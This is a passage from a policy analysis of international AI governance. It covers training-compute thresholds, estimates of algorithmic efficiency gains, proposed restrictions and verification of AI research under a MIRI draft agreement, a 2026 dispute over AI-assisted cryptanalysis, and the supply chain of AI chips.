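The first figure comes from Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), and the last two come from its list. The counts for 10^25 and 10^26 must be well out of date. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the EU line in the following months. The projection of about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 is the middle of a range from about 10 to 80, and today's number is probably in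 that range.

### Which computations count

A compute threshold needs a rule for what counts toward the total. The EU counts the cumulative compute used to train a model. The 2023 US executive order required developers to report on models above 10^26 operations, but it left unclear whether fine-tuning counted, according to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025). The paper recommends counting fine-tuning once it becomes substantial, and making an allowance for compute that a developer saves by building on an earlier model. The MIRI draft avoids some of this doubt by defining a training run as any process that adjusts a model's weights, including fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and large searches for good training settings.

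Often the choice makes little difference. *Thomson* puts the larger of its two main models at 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP over all stages, and a related earlier model at 5.1 × 10^20, about a thousandth as much. The choice matters more when a developer starts from a model that took a lot of compute to train.

Developers could also split a run among several sites. The MIRI draft therefore treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, have fast connections between them, or work on the same task over a network. It also forbids owners from dispersing chips to avoid the limit, and it caps the combined memory of an unmonitored cluster, because training spread over several sites needs a lot of memory at each. Barnett warns that better methods of distributed training could still let developers train dangerous models on clusters that each comply with the rules. Governments could respond with lower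 limits on chips or memory, checks on internet traffic, or more intelligence work. Lower limits would mean inspecting more people, and a competent adversary might defeat the traffic checks.

A threshold should count all the compute that went into a finished model's weights, wherever and whenever the developer used it. That requires records covering several years and sites. A company under a legal duty can keep them, but an inspector in a rival state would need a way to confirm that they are complete.

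### Choosing the number

Proposals differ widely on where to set the threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight of them and finds that only four name a figure. Their bans start at points ranging from 10^24 FLOP, in the MIRI draft, to 10^27, in plans by Aguirre and by Andrea Miotti, who co-wrote the MAGIC proposal. Miotti and Aguirre would also require licensing or monitoring from 10^25. *How to Catch a GPU* lists *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* as a ban at 10^25, although that white paper also describes the figure as a ceiling that triggers closer scrutiny.

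Miotti and Aguirre would also cap the speed of any single cluster, at 10^19 and 10^20 FLOP/s respectively. These caps correspond to roughly 10,000 and 100,000 H100s running at full speed on 16-bit numbers. A cluster at Miotti's cap would need about three years to reach 10^27 FLOP, and one at Aguirre's cap about four months. The caps lengthen breakout time, because an operator who ignored the training ban would still need months or years to exceed the compute threshold.

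A high compute threshold is easier for industry to accept but may take effect too late to matter. President Joe Biden's executive order set its reporting threshold for models at 10^26 operations in October 2023. At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos knew of no model above it. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, a month before xAI released Grok-3, the first model that Epoch AI places above that threshold.

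The largest training runs may already exceed even 10^27 FLOP. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) estimates the largest runs of 2026 at about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates the biggest current models at about 1.3 × 10^27 and says Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 is probably one of them. Both figures are outsiders' estimates, and they differ by a factor of about four. If the higher one is right, a ban at 10^27 would stop further growth but leave at least one existing model above the limit.

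A low compute threshold restricts work that few people would call dangerous. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* gives 3 × 10^24 FLOP as the minimum Brazil or Mexico would need to train a useful national model, which it places below the frontier. The MIRI draft would forbid such a run. The budget for A.X K2, the South Korean model, would probably also allow a run large enough to be banned. The larger model in *Thomson* used less than a twentieth of the compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk and applies its stricter duties, but under the MIRI draft its makers would need at least written consent from American and Chinese inspectors. If the work counted as further training of an older model, the draft would prohibit it.

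The number of cases would also be a burden. The 324 models above 10^23 in May 2025 had accumulated over several years, but Epoch AI warns that it probably misses many models at that scale. The approval band in the MIRI draft starts ten times lower. Inspectors from two rival governments would have to visit every site in person and read every developer's code, which seems unworkable unless most developers stopped training in that band or the inspectors learned to approve routine runs quickly.

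Low compute thresholds are also harder to enforce from a distance, because power use can help reveal very large training runs but would be little help in detecting smaller ones. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* estimates that a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP uses about 83 gigawatt-hours, or roughly four days of Estonia's electricity consumption. At the same efficiency, a run of 10^24 FLOP uses about 280 megawatt-hours, or the annual use of about 27 American homes.

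Having two thresholds makes it easier to choose where to set them, because a supervised band below a ban lets regulators see what is coming, but each threshold can still be too high or too low. Regulators will also have reasons to move the two in opposite directions over time. GovAI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, so regulators who want to concentrate on the leading models will be tempted to raise the EU threshold. The threshold for a ban meant to keep a particular ability out of reach would have to come down, because developers need less compute for the same result each year. The Commission can change the EU threshold, but it had not committed to doing so when Bertuzzi wrote in April 2026.

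The argument for starting with a low threshold is that a government can later raise a limit that proves too strict, but it cannot be sure of deleting every copy of a dangerous model. However, a strict limit imposes burdens from the first day, and states that find them too heavy may refuse to join. A ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP that China or the United States rejects would protect people less than a ban above 10^26 FLOP that both observe.

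Experience so far does not show that training with 10^24 FLOP was dangerous in 2025, since dozens of models trained with more compute were in use. Scher and colleagues do not claim that it was. They argue for the threshold because of what later methods could do with the same compute, and because it is uncertain where danger begins. Someone who expects methods to improve slowly, or who trusts a research ban to hold them back, has much less reason to accept such a low threshold.

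If an agreement bans training runs above the threshold, their benefits are lost, apart from any exceptions its technical body allows. If the agreement instead reserves those runs for an international body, that body could train a model for Brazil or Mexico and supply it, much as the Atomic Development Authority would have supplied fuel to national power stations. The threshold for reserved runs could therefore be lower than the threshold for a ban without ordinary users losing more, provided that the body had the capacity to do the work and states trusted it to do so fairly.

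## How more efficient algorithms move the training threshold

A fixed training-compute threshold weakens every year because developers need less compute to reach the same level of capability. This improvement in algorithmic efficiency comes from better model designs, training procedures and data. A ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP therefore allows more capable models each year, even if everyone complies.

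Researchers usually describe the trend with a single number, g, the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls in a year. If a model takes C FLOP to train today, then after t years an equally capable one takes:

C ÷ g^t

With g = 3, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take about 3.3 × 10^25 next year and 1.1 × 10^25 the year after. The formula assumes that progress is smooth and equally useful to large and small developers. Neither assumption is quite true, but the formula shows how strongly the required compute depends on g, and published estimates of g range from about 3 to about 60.

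### Estimates of the yearly factor

The estimate of 3 comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They used results for about 230 models from 2012 to 2023, and measured capability by how well a model predicts the next word in standard collections of text. They fitted an equation that links a model's prediction error to its size, training data and date. The compute needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months. The uncertainty range was 5 to 14 months, so g could be anywhere from about 2 to 5.

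That estimate is now mostly of historical interest. It covers only pre-training up to 2023, so it misses the post-training gains behind much of the progress since. It also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any one time. The economist Parker Whitfill objects to this assumption and argues that the true rate could be as much as nine times slower, according to Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress*, a 2026 review of such estimates.

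Later estimates are based on tests of skill instead of word prediction. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses data from the evaluation organisation METR on the length of tasks that models can complete half the time. It puts g at about 3.5 with post-training included, though one step of the calculation relies on only two model families. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) merges scores from many tests into one index, and its main method gives about 6. A simpler check, which looks for newer models that match an older model's score with less compute, gives a median near 10, but individual cases range from 2 to 400.

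The highest estimate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, who also worked on the MIRI draft. Scher grouped models from 2023 to 2025 by their score on an index of ten benchmarks. For each score, Scher drew a line through the models that had reached it with less training compute than any before them. The training compute needed for a given score fell 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold a year on a weighted average of the lines.

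The average is less reliable than the median. One trend line fell by a factor of nearly 30,000 a year, partly because xAI's Grok 3, the first model to reach that score, used an unusually large training run. When Scher left out Grok 3 and another compute-heavy model, the average dropped to 44 but the median stayed at 16. A critic replying to the full post objected that developers increasingly tune their models to the benchmarks, and that newer models make up for using less compute in training by using more when they run. Even so, their forecasts for the year to September 2026 were fairly close. Scher expected the compute needed to match one leading open model to fall 20-fold, and the critic expected about 13-fold.

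Anson Ho, who wrote the Epoch AI review and co-wrote the 2024 estimate of 3, now guesses a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. Ho calls the evidence shoddy but thinks it unlikely that several different methods would all point to rapid progress by coincidence.

### Why the estimates differ

The low and high figures partly measure different things. Scher's figure describes catching up, meaning how quickly a second developer can match, with less compute, a level that someone has already reached. The 2024 estimate is closer to measuring how far improved methods help the leaders go beyond that level. Catching up is easier because the follower knows the result is possible and can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of an earlier model, BERT, for about 3% of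 the training compute, not counting the compute that went into BERT.

The estimates also leave out the cost of running the model. Scher compares two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months later, scored higher, and took roughly a tenth of the training compute, but it cost more to use because it wrote much longer answers.

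A compute threshold is meant to keep a known level of capability away from people who do not yet have it, so the rate of catching up is usually the relevant one. But this rate may overstate the danger under a worldwide ban, because nobody can distil a dangerous ability that no model has yet. The high estimates apply most directly to what published models can already do.

### Sixteen chips and a model of 10^26 FLOP

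The largest cluster that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored is 16 H100s, which could do about 5 × 10^23 FLOP in a year. Suppose a dangerous model would take 10^26 FLOP with today's methods, or 200 times as much. If algorithms become g times more efficient each year, 16 chips would be enough after log(200)/log(g) years. The table gives the number of years for other levels of compute.

| Compute available | FLOP | Years at g = 3 | Years at g = 10 | Years at g = 60 |
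|---|---|---|---|---|
| The MIRI draft's limit | 10^24 | 4.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 16 H100s for a year | 5 × 10^23 | 4.8 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| 8 H100s for a year | 2.5 × 10^23 | 5.5 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| 1 H100 for a year | 3 × 10^22 | 7.4 | 3.5 | 2.0 |

The starting figure of 10^26 is only an illustration. If the true figure were ten times higher, every date would be later by about two years at g = 3, one year at g = 10 and seven months at g = 60. An error in g matters more than a tenfold error in the starting figure.

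### Jumps

The table assumes steady progress, which regulators could watch and plan for, but some improvements arrive all at once. The best-known is the transformer, a network design from 2017 that nearly all language models now use. Ho and colleagues estimate that it cut the compute needed about sevenfold, with a range of 3 to 46. A sevenfold cut equals nearly two years of progress at the usual rate they estimate. If a discovery of that size came early in the example above, 16 chips would be enough after about 3 years at g = 3, instead of 4.8.

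Progress may consist largely of such jumps. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, took a small modern transformer and removed its improvements one at a time. Most had each saved less than half the compute. Much larger gains came from the move to the transformer and from a later correction to how developers divided compute between model size and data. By the researchers' extrapolation, those two changes account for 88% of the explained progress on a logarithmic scale.

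Scher and colleagues worry about sudden jumps in algorithmic efficiency because there might be little warning. One answer is to set the limit low enough to allow for a jump in advance. If that jump were as large as the transformer's, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would have to start at about 1.4 × 10^23, which 16 H100s could reach in a little over three months. Even that lower limit would not account for the steady progress that would continue alongside the jump.

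### Two failures and the replies to them

As algorithms become more efficient, Barnett's two conditions for a working threshold fail one after the other. First, developers become able to train a dangerous model with less compute than the limit, on chips that inspectors monitor. The run would be lawful unless the inspectors refused to approve it. Later, developers become able to train the model on clusters too small to monitor, so inspectors would not see the run.

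With the MIRI draft's numbers, the second failure follows the first by about eight months at g = 3 and two months at g = 60, because the limit of 10^24 FLOP is only twice what 16 H100s can do in a year. The second failure could come sooner than the table suggests, since Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, found by simulation that training spread over many small sites could exceed a limit of 10^24 FLOP.

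Lowering the limit deals with the first failure, and it is less harsh than it sounds because useful models need less compute too. If the limit falls at the same rate as the compute needed, a country that could train a modest national model last year can train an equally good one this year. The rule would tighten only for kinds of model whose methods improve more slowly than those of language models. But a lower limit does not address unmonitored chips. Once the limit drops below what a permitted cluster can do in a few weeks, inspectors have no practical way to enforce it against those clusters' owners.

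**Shrinking the unmonitored cluster.** Halving the 16-chip limit would gain about eight months at g = 3, four at g = 10 and two at g = 60. To keep up, the limit would have to fall by a factor of g every year. It would fall below a single H100 after two and a half years at g = 3, and after eight months at g = 60. Each cut would also bring more owners under monitoring, and their clusters would be harder to find.

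The MIRI draft caps the memory of an unmonitored cluster at 1,280 gigabytes, the total for 16 H100s, and Rahman also recommends memory limits. Such a cap makes it harder to split a training run between sites, but if better methods produce the same capability in a smaller model, that model can fit under the cap.

At best, the three replies delay the second failure. Chips also keep getting cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes from the two trends together that the amount of monitored compute has to grow or be large from the beginning. The MIRI draft counts in H100-equivalents, so a faster chip uses up more of the allowance without raising the legal limit. But as chips get cheaper, an ordinary buyer can afford more of that allowance each year.

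If the decline continues, the limit will eventually cover training on home computers. In Barnett's example, compute controls stop working once someone can train a dangerous model on one consumer graphics card. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers, and think it would be wrong to do so. This is their main reason for also wanting to restrict research on better training methods.

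The decline might slow even without such restrictions. Epoch AI's *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities?*, by a University of Chicago team, found that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test, so a ban on large runs might itself reduce g. But Barnett (2025) argues in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* that compute limits alone are unlikely to slow progress dramatically. g could also rise sharply if AI systems take over much of the research.

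### Who may move the line

When a training threshold has to fall because algorithms have improved, someone must have the power to lower it. The MIRI draft's emergency procedure lets the head of its technical body change the FLOP limits, or the limit on the size of unmonitored clusters, for thirty days.

Thirty days is short enough, since even at g = 60 the compute needed for a given capability falls by less than 30% in a month. The difficulty comes afterwards, when the Executive Council can keep the change only if the United States and China both agree. If they disagree, the old limit returns and becomes less effective every month. A government that wanted more capable models could veto each attempt to lower the limit and wait, without having to propose raising it.

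An agreement could reverse this by scheduling a cut every year that takes effect unless the Council votes to stop it. A veto would then let the cut go ahead. But the drafters would have to choose the size of the cut in advance, and estimates of g differ too much to guide that choice. After three years, a limit of 10^24 would fall to 3.7 × 10^22 with a threefold yearly cut and to 10^21 with a tenfold one. Sixteen H100s can do 10^21 FLOP in less than a day. A smaller scheduled cut, with the emergency power kept for jumps in efficiency, seems more workable.

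Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that the EU AI Act contains no automatic formula for updating its threshold. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* recommends a yearly review. That would be tolerable if algorithms became three times as efficient each year (g = 3), but at g = 10 the threshold could be ten times too high by the next review.

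### Whether the largest developers stay ahead

A common reply is that more efficient algorithms help everyone, and help the owners of the largest clusters most. If a new method cuts the compute needed for training by a factor of ten, a company with 100,000 chips can use the freed chips to train a better model. The most capable models would then always be above the threshold, however much the models below it improved.

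Gundlach and colleagues provide the best evidence that the gains from better algorithms grow with the size of the training run. They found that the transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM, the design that preceded it, to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times less to reach a better one, which takes a larger run. They calculate that a decade of better methods might be worth only a factor of 20 to someone training with 10^16 FLOP, which is less than the gain from better hardware over the same period. The largest developers gained a factor in the thousands.

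This is reassuring about very small computers, and it agrees with Ho and colleagues, who found no compelling evidence that extremely small models could match much larger ones. The last row of the table is therefore the least certain. The result is less reassuring about a cluster of 16 H100s, which the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored. Gundlach and colleagues put the scale of 2023 models at about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, and 16 H100s can do nearly 40 times that in a year. By the standards of their study, this cluster is large, and its owner would get most of the benefit.

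They also experimented only on small models and extrapolated the result to training runs about 100,000 times larger. They did not test improvements in data, which Epoch AI suspects explain much of the recent progress, since models kept improving over a year in which training compute grew little.

If the largest developers do stay ahead, their lead helps a government that wants to keep ahead of its rivals or use the best models for defence, but it does not help an agreement meant to keep a particular ability, such as designing a pathogen, out of everyone's reach. A model with that ability is just as dangerous when better models exist, unless the better ones can protect people from it.

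The argument matters more for the choice between reserving large runs and prohibiting them. Suppose only an international body could train with 10^27 FLOP, while everyone else stopped at 10^24. By the same formula, the body would reach a given capability about six years before the others at g = 3, three years before at g = 10, and 20 months before at g = 60. It could spend that time testing what such models can do and preparing defences. The lead would shrink if the body let outsiders use its best models freely, because they could then train their own models on the outputs.

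## Research on better training methods

A training-compute threshold limits how much computation goes into a model but not how well its developers use that computation. Researchers at MIRI have therefore proposed restricting research on training methods as well. Barnett thinks governments would need some restriction of this kind to hold AI back for more than a few months. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but include it in their draft because they expect the compute limits to fail without it.

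### The argument and its premises

Proponents of restricting this research argue that a model's capability depends on both the scale of its training and the methods its developers use. A limit on scale leaves people free to improve the methods, and with good enough methods, someone could train a dangerous model within the limit. They also argue that restricting research would slow the improvement enough to matter.

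The first premise is incomplete, though few people dispute it. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) counts data as a third input alongside compute and algorithms, and a developer can improve a model with better data without changing the algorithm. Scher suggests limiting AI-generated training text or the subjects that the data covers, but concedes that negotiators may find it hard to define an improvement in data.

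The second premise is more doubtful. If new methods came only from large experiments, a limit on large runs would by itself slow research, and the second line would add little. Barnett's 2025 study traced the innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had produced about half of them with less than eight H100-equivalents, or around 10^21 FLOP in total, which eight H100s can perform in about a day and a half. The MIRI draft would leave a cluster of that size unmonitored, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all such clusters.

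Other evidence suggests that scale matters. Industry engineers report that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in larger ones. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage grew with the size of the run, so a small test would have understated it. Barnett's figure also counts only ideas that were used in two successful models, after firms with large clusters had separated them from the failures. A researcher with eight chips could have the same ideas but would struggle to tell which were worth keeping. A compute limit would therefore probably slow research without stopping it.

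The third premise holds if algorithms keep becoming more efficient. Scher and colleagues also worry that some approach other than deep learning (the training of large neural networks) might succeed with far less compute. That worry is a weak basis for a restriction today, because nobody can say which research the restriction should cover.

There is only an informal guess about the fourth premise. Scher expects that if states made the research a crime, total effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, as investors withdrew and most people obeyed the law. If progress slowed in proportion, a fall to 10% would stretch the 4.8 years in the earlier example (16 chips, g = 3) to 48 years. Progress would probably slow less than that, since the remaining researchers could concentrate on the best ideas and AI systems may do much of the work. Even a ban that many people broke, though,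 could keep a compute threshold useful for years longer.

### Article VIII of the MIRI draft

Article VIII restricts only research that would "materially advance toward ASI", meaning artificial superintelligence, or undermine verification. It lists four topics:

- better methods of training general-purpose models, if they would significantly raise capability towards superintelligence or dramatically cut the compute needed;
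- methods for training outside monitored sites or evading the compute limits;
- advances in the manufacture of AI chips;
- the design of faster or more efficient AI chips.

A division of the technical body would sort this research into controlled and prohibited work. States would have to monitor controlled research and open it to the division's review, so it would be close to a licensed activity. They would have to prevent prohibited research, and could not fund, host, teach or publish it. The article reserves nothing for an international body, whereas the 1946 plan reserved research on explosives for the Authority.

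The draft permits and encourages application-specific research, such as work on medical diagnosis, climate modelling or robots for particular tasks, provided it does not advance general capabilities. That condition would be hard to apply. The transformer, for example, came out of work on machine translation, and an official reviewing it in 2017 could easily have classed it as a translation tool.

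For runs above 10^22 FLOP, the draft avoids some of this difficulty by listing approved techniques. Inspectors reading the code would only have to check whether a method was on the list, without judging whether it was dangerous. Scher considers this kind of review especially valuable because a group that secretly developed a better method would want to use it on a large cluster, and most large clusters would be monitored. The review would not stop the group from using the method on hidden chips, and it would delay harmless new methods until the technical body approved them.

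Scher and colleagues take their main precedent from the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Congress passed while American diplomats were promoting the Baruch Plan. The Act defined "restricted data" as "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", along with data on producing fissionable material and using it to generate power. This information was secret unless the new Atomic Energy Commission decided that publishing it would do no harm. Lawyers call this the "born secret" doctrine, because it can apply to information that a private person works out alone.

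The Act is a better precedent for keeping research secret than for halting it. It controlled who could learn about atomic weapons, while government laboratories went on improving them. Congress also had to loosen it in 1954 so that private companies could receive some of the data and build a civil nuclear industry. In AI, private firms already hold most of the knowledge, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge.

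### How states could check on researchers

Compliance would depend on watching people as well as chips. Scher and colleagues give rough counts of the groups that states might have to watch.

| Group | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| People critical to frontier development | Hundreds |
| Technical staff of the top AI companies | 5,000 |
| People who attend the top AI conferences | 70,000 |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | 1 million |
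| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions to tens of millions |

Scher treats tens of thousands of people as a reasonable overall figure, and states could plausibly keep in touch with that many. Under Article IX of the draft, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations. One precedent is the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, which kept former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs so that they had less reason to sell their skills.

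Scher's June 2026 paper lists 28 mechanisms. Some aim to uncover secret projects, and Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the most effective of these. The US Securities and Exchange Commission offers a model for rewarding informants. It pays them 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid over $2 billion since 2010. Other mechanisms apply to organisations that have declared themselves. These organisations might have to register research plans in advance and let an AI system screen their code for forbidden work. The system could report only violations, so foreign inspectors would not see trade secrets. A third group applies to declared chips, and a fourth would keep algorithms, data and research-capable models from spreading.

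The paper does not settle which research to restrict, and Scher remains uncertain how easily countries could verify a restriction. The hardest problem is a secret data centre, where researchers could run experiments and AI systems could work through ideas. Inspectors cannot review code and chip use at a site they do not know about. Tests of finished models might reveal an unexplained gain in capability, which would justify further investigation but not prove a breach. Some remedies for secret sites also have little track record. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, lets states demand inspections at short notice, but no state has ever done so.

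Barnett points out that states which keep inspectors out of military data centres may also keep them out of classified research programmes. This matters even if no such programme exists, because a rival cannot confirm its absence. Researchers could also move to countries that refuse to cooperate. But there are few leading specialists, so a government would find it hard to recruit many of them into a secret programme without anyone noticing.

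### Limiting the share of chips used for research

Another approach is to regulate how much computing power a company uses for research, whatever the topic. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded with four options for domestic rules in *How to pace the US frontier*, written for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. They think the same options are promising for an international agreement.

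Their simplest option is a temporary pause, which the government could enforce by requiring companies to spend all their compute on serving customers. A more lasting option would set minimum shares of compute, for example 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research. Auditors with access to the companies would check the shares, and the government would adjust them as it measured how fast capabilities were rising. A third option would limit the models that companies may use to automate AI research, and a fourth would cap the risk that companies may impose, as judged by outside assessors.

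With those example figures, 5% of compute would be left for everything else, including training better models. The rule would also cover the experiments that a training-compute threshold misses, which Epoch AI found to use more compute than final training runs. Auditors would not have to decide whether a project was really about safety, because companies would have to publish the code and outputs of the 25%, with limited exceptions. A company that used this share to make its models more capable would give its discoveries to competitors.

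The publication rule conflicts with Article VIII, which forbids publishing prohibited research. If a safety team accidentally found a much more efficient training method, the publication rule would normally make it public, but Article VIII would prohibit this. An agreement could hardly adopt both proposals without an exception for such findings.

A rule about shares also leaves large companies with a lot of research compute. The owner of 100,000 H100s could devote 5,000 of them to unrestricted work. By the earlier arithmetic, those chips could do 10^21 FLOP in about three minutes and 10^26 FLOP in under eight months. If the company doubled its chips, its research compute would double too. Outside customers could also use the models they rent to do AI research. So the rule would slow companies down without putting any particular method or capability out of reach, and the minimum shares would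 have to rise over time to keep slowing them.

The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, proposes a conditional version. Regulators would specify in advance which kinds of automated AI research were likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds. A company that crossed one would have an incentive to move compute and staff to other work, such as serving customers and developing applications. This would cost less than a permanent minimum, but it depends on regulators recognising the dangerous point before companies pass it.

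### Cryptography as a test case

In late 2026, a government's attempt to restrict research by subject led to a dispute. Cryptography protects bank transfers, messages and much else on the internet, and cryptographers test it by trying to break it. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that the company's researchers had found with an AI model. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. The other improved on earlier attacks against a shortened form of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected systems in use, and the company published both.

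Later findings worried the US government more. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA) about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause this work, partly because officials feared China could steal the results. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that the agency also wanted any further research confined to a small team that coordinated closely with it.

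On 5 December the two companies responded in a joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026). They confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new US standards for resisting quantum computers. Both companies said they would move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027. They announced no pause, but *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports that they restricted access to the research. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they will not publish their methods.

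Accounts differ on whether the work stopped. According to a Reuters report of 6 December, summarised by Faisal (2026) in *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking*, all three companies had paused it, Anthropic since October and Google since November. VandeHei found it unclear whether all of them had. Reuters also reported that the NSA was considering further rules that would require security clearances for people doing sensitive code-breaking work with AI, limit commercial users' searches for weaknesses, and let the agency see significant findings first.

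Clearances would make the work a licensed activity under one government but would not bind laboratories in other countries. Other states would have little reason to accept an international version run by the NSA, which breaks foreign codes itself. The line between permitted and reserved work would also be hard to see, because the companies found the weaknesses by testing general-purpose models rather than in a separate code-breaking laboratory that could be closed.

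The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner, accepts careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) argues that attempts to break a system make cryptography stronger, and that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The companies also noted that "American labs are not the only research labs". Constantin (2026), in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, quotes a blunter statement that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". In July, in remarks reproduced by Willison (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green had welcomed AI code-breaking because the world was already replacing its older systems, but he made an exception for the case in which AI undermined all the mathematical problems on which cryptography relies.

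This is a good argument about cryptography, because a defender who learns of a weakness can switch to another system. It applies less well to training methods. A government that discovers a cheaper way to train a dangerous model gets some warning, but it can't switch to anything that would make the discovery harmless. Even in cryptography, the companies chose to report the flaws and withhold the methods. The episode therefore supports limits on publishing more than a ban on research.

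The United States has tried such limits before. Until 1996 its arms export rules treated cryptographic techniques as defence articles. Scher and colleagues also note that government agencies have placed hundreds of secrecy orders on cryptography-related patents.

### Objections and replies

Article VIII would restrict freedom of inquiry more than secrecy orders do, because it would let governments punish researchers for teaching or publishing an idea and track them from job to job. American courts have not settled whether even the "born secret" rule is constitutional. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

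Scher and colleagues reply that the restricted field is narrow, and that scientists have sometimes accepted limits voluntarily. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists agreed to guidelines that ruled out certain experiments with recombinant DNA, but not a general direction of research. Scher and colleagues concede that governments could misuse the monitoring for political repression or to suppress legitimate work. Safeguards could reduce that danger, but whether the remaining danger is acceptable depends on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is without the restriction.

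A second objection is that the borders are vague. Article VIII uses words such as "significantly" and "dramatically" without giving numbers. Under the draft, the technical body could answer researchers' questions and revise the categories, much as the US agency that oversees nuclear secrets already makes everyday decisions about what counts as one. If researchers registered their plans beforehand, they would be less likely to break the rules by accident. But Scher acknowledges that predicting the effects of research is inherently difficult, and an American or Chinese reviewer would sometimes judge work that could benefit a rival. Cautious reviewers would refuse a lot of harmless research, and permissive ones might approve an advance as important as the transformer.

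No authority can recall published results. The *Progressive* case ended after a newspaper printed similar information, and Barnett considers continued progress in algorithms almost impossible to reverse. A research restriction can only prevent further improvements, although the approved list could still keep a published method out of monitored clusters. The draft would also have states set up secure channels for reporting and containing accidental discoveries, which would work best when researchers noticed the danger before publishing. Anyone with unmonitored chips could still use methods published before the agreement began, so negotiators would have to set the compute limits low enough to allow for them.

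## Chip fabrication

Governments could also control the supply of chips, and the earliest practical place to start is the small number of plants that make them. The provisional pairing matched chip fabrication with uranium enrichment.

Chip fabrication, like uranium enrichment, is a very difficult industrial stage that turns a common material into something a dangerous programme needs in bulk. Enrichment concentrates uranium-235, which makes up only about 0.7% of natural uranium, and a simple bomb takes tens of kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Fabrication prints billions of transistors on silicon to make chips, and training a frontier model takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Few states or firms can afford either stage. Outsiders can see both, because they require large buildings, a lot of electricity and machines that only a few suppliers sell. Both also come well before the harm, so a government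 that controls them has less need to find a hidden workshop or training run later.

Sources differ on where chips fit in the nuclear analogy. Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares chips with uranium and training with enrichment, whereas *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* treats a chip as a kind of centrifuge. The centrifuge is the better match in one important respect, because a chip can train one model after another, while a bomb uses up its uranium. Controlling fabrication therefore limits how fast the world's computing capacity grows but does not reduce existing capacity.

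### Who makes AI chips

An AI chip is several pieces of silicon in one package. Logic dies do the calculations, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) hold the data and feed it quickly to the logic dies. A manufacturer mounts both on a densely wired base, a step known as advanced packaging.

Companies such as Nvidia design AI chips but do not make them. Most of the logic dies come from Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which prints the finest circuits with machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch firm ASML builds these machines. The industry labels each generation of manufacturing process with a length in nanometres, and a smaller number means more transistors in the same area. The leading AI chips of 2025 were made with three- to five-nanometre processes.

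Epoch AI estimates how much of the world's supply of each main component the four largest AI chip designers used in 2025.

| Stage | Main firms | Share used by Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | No estimate |
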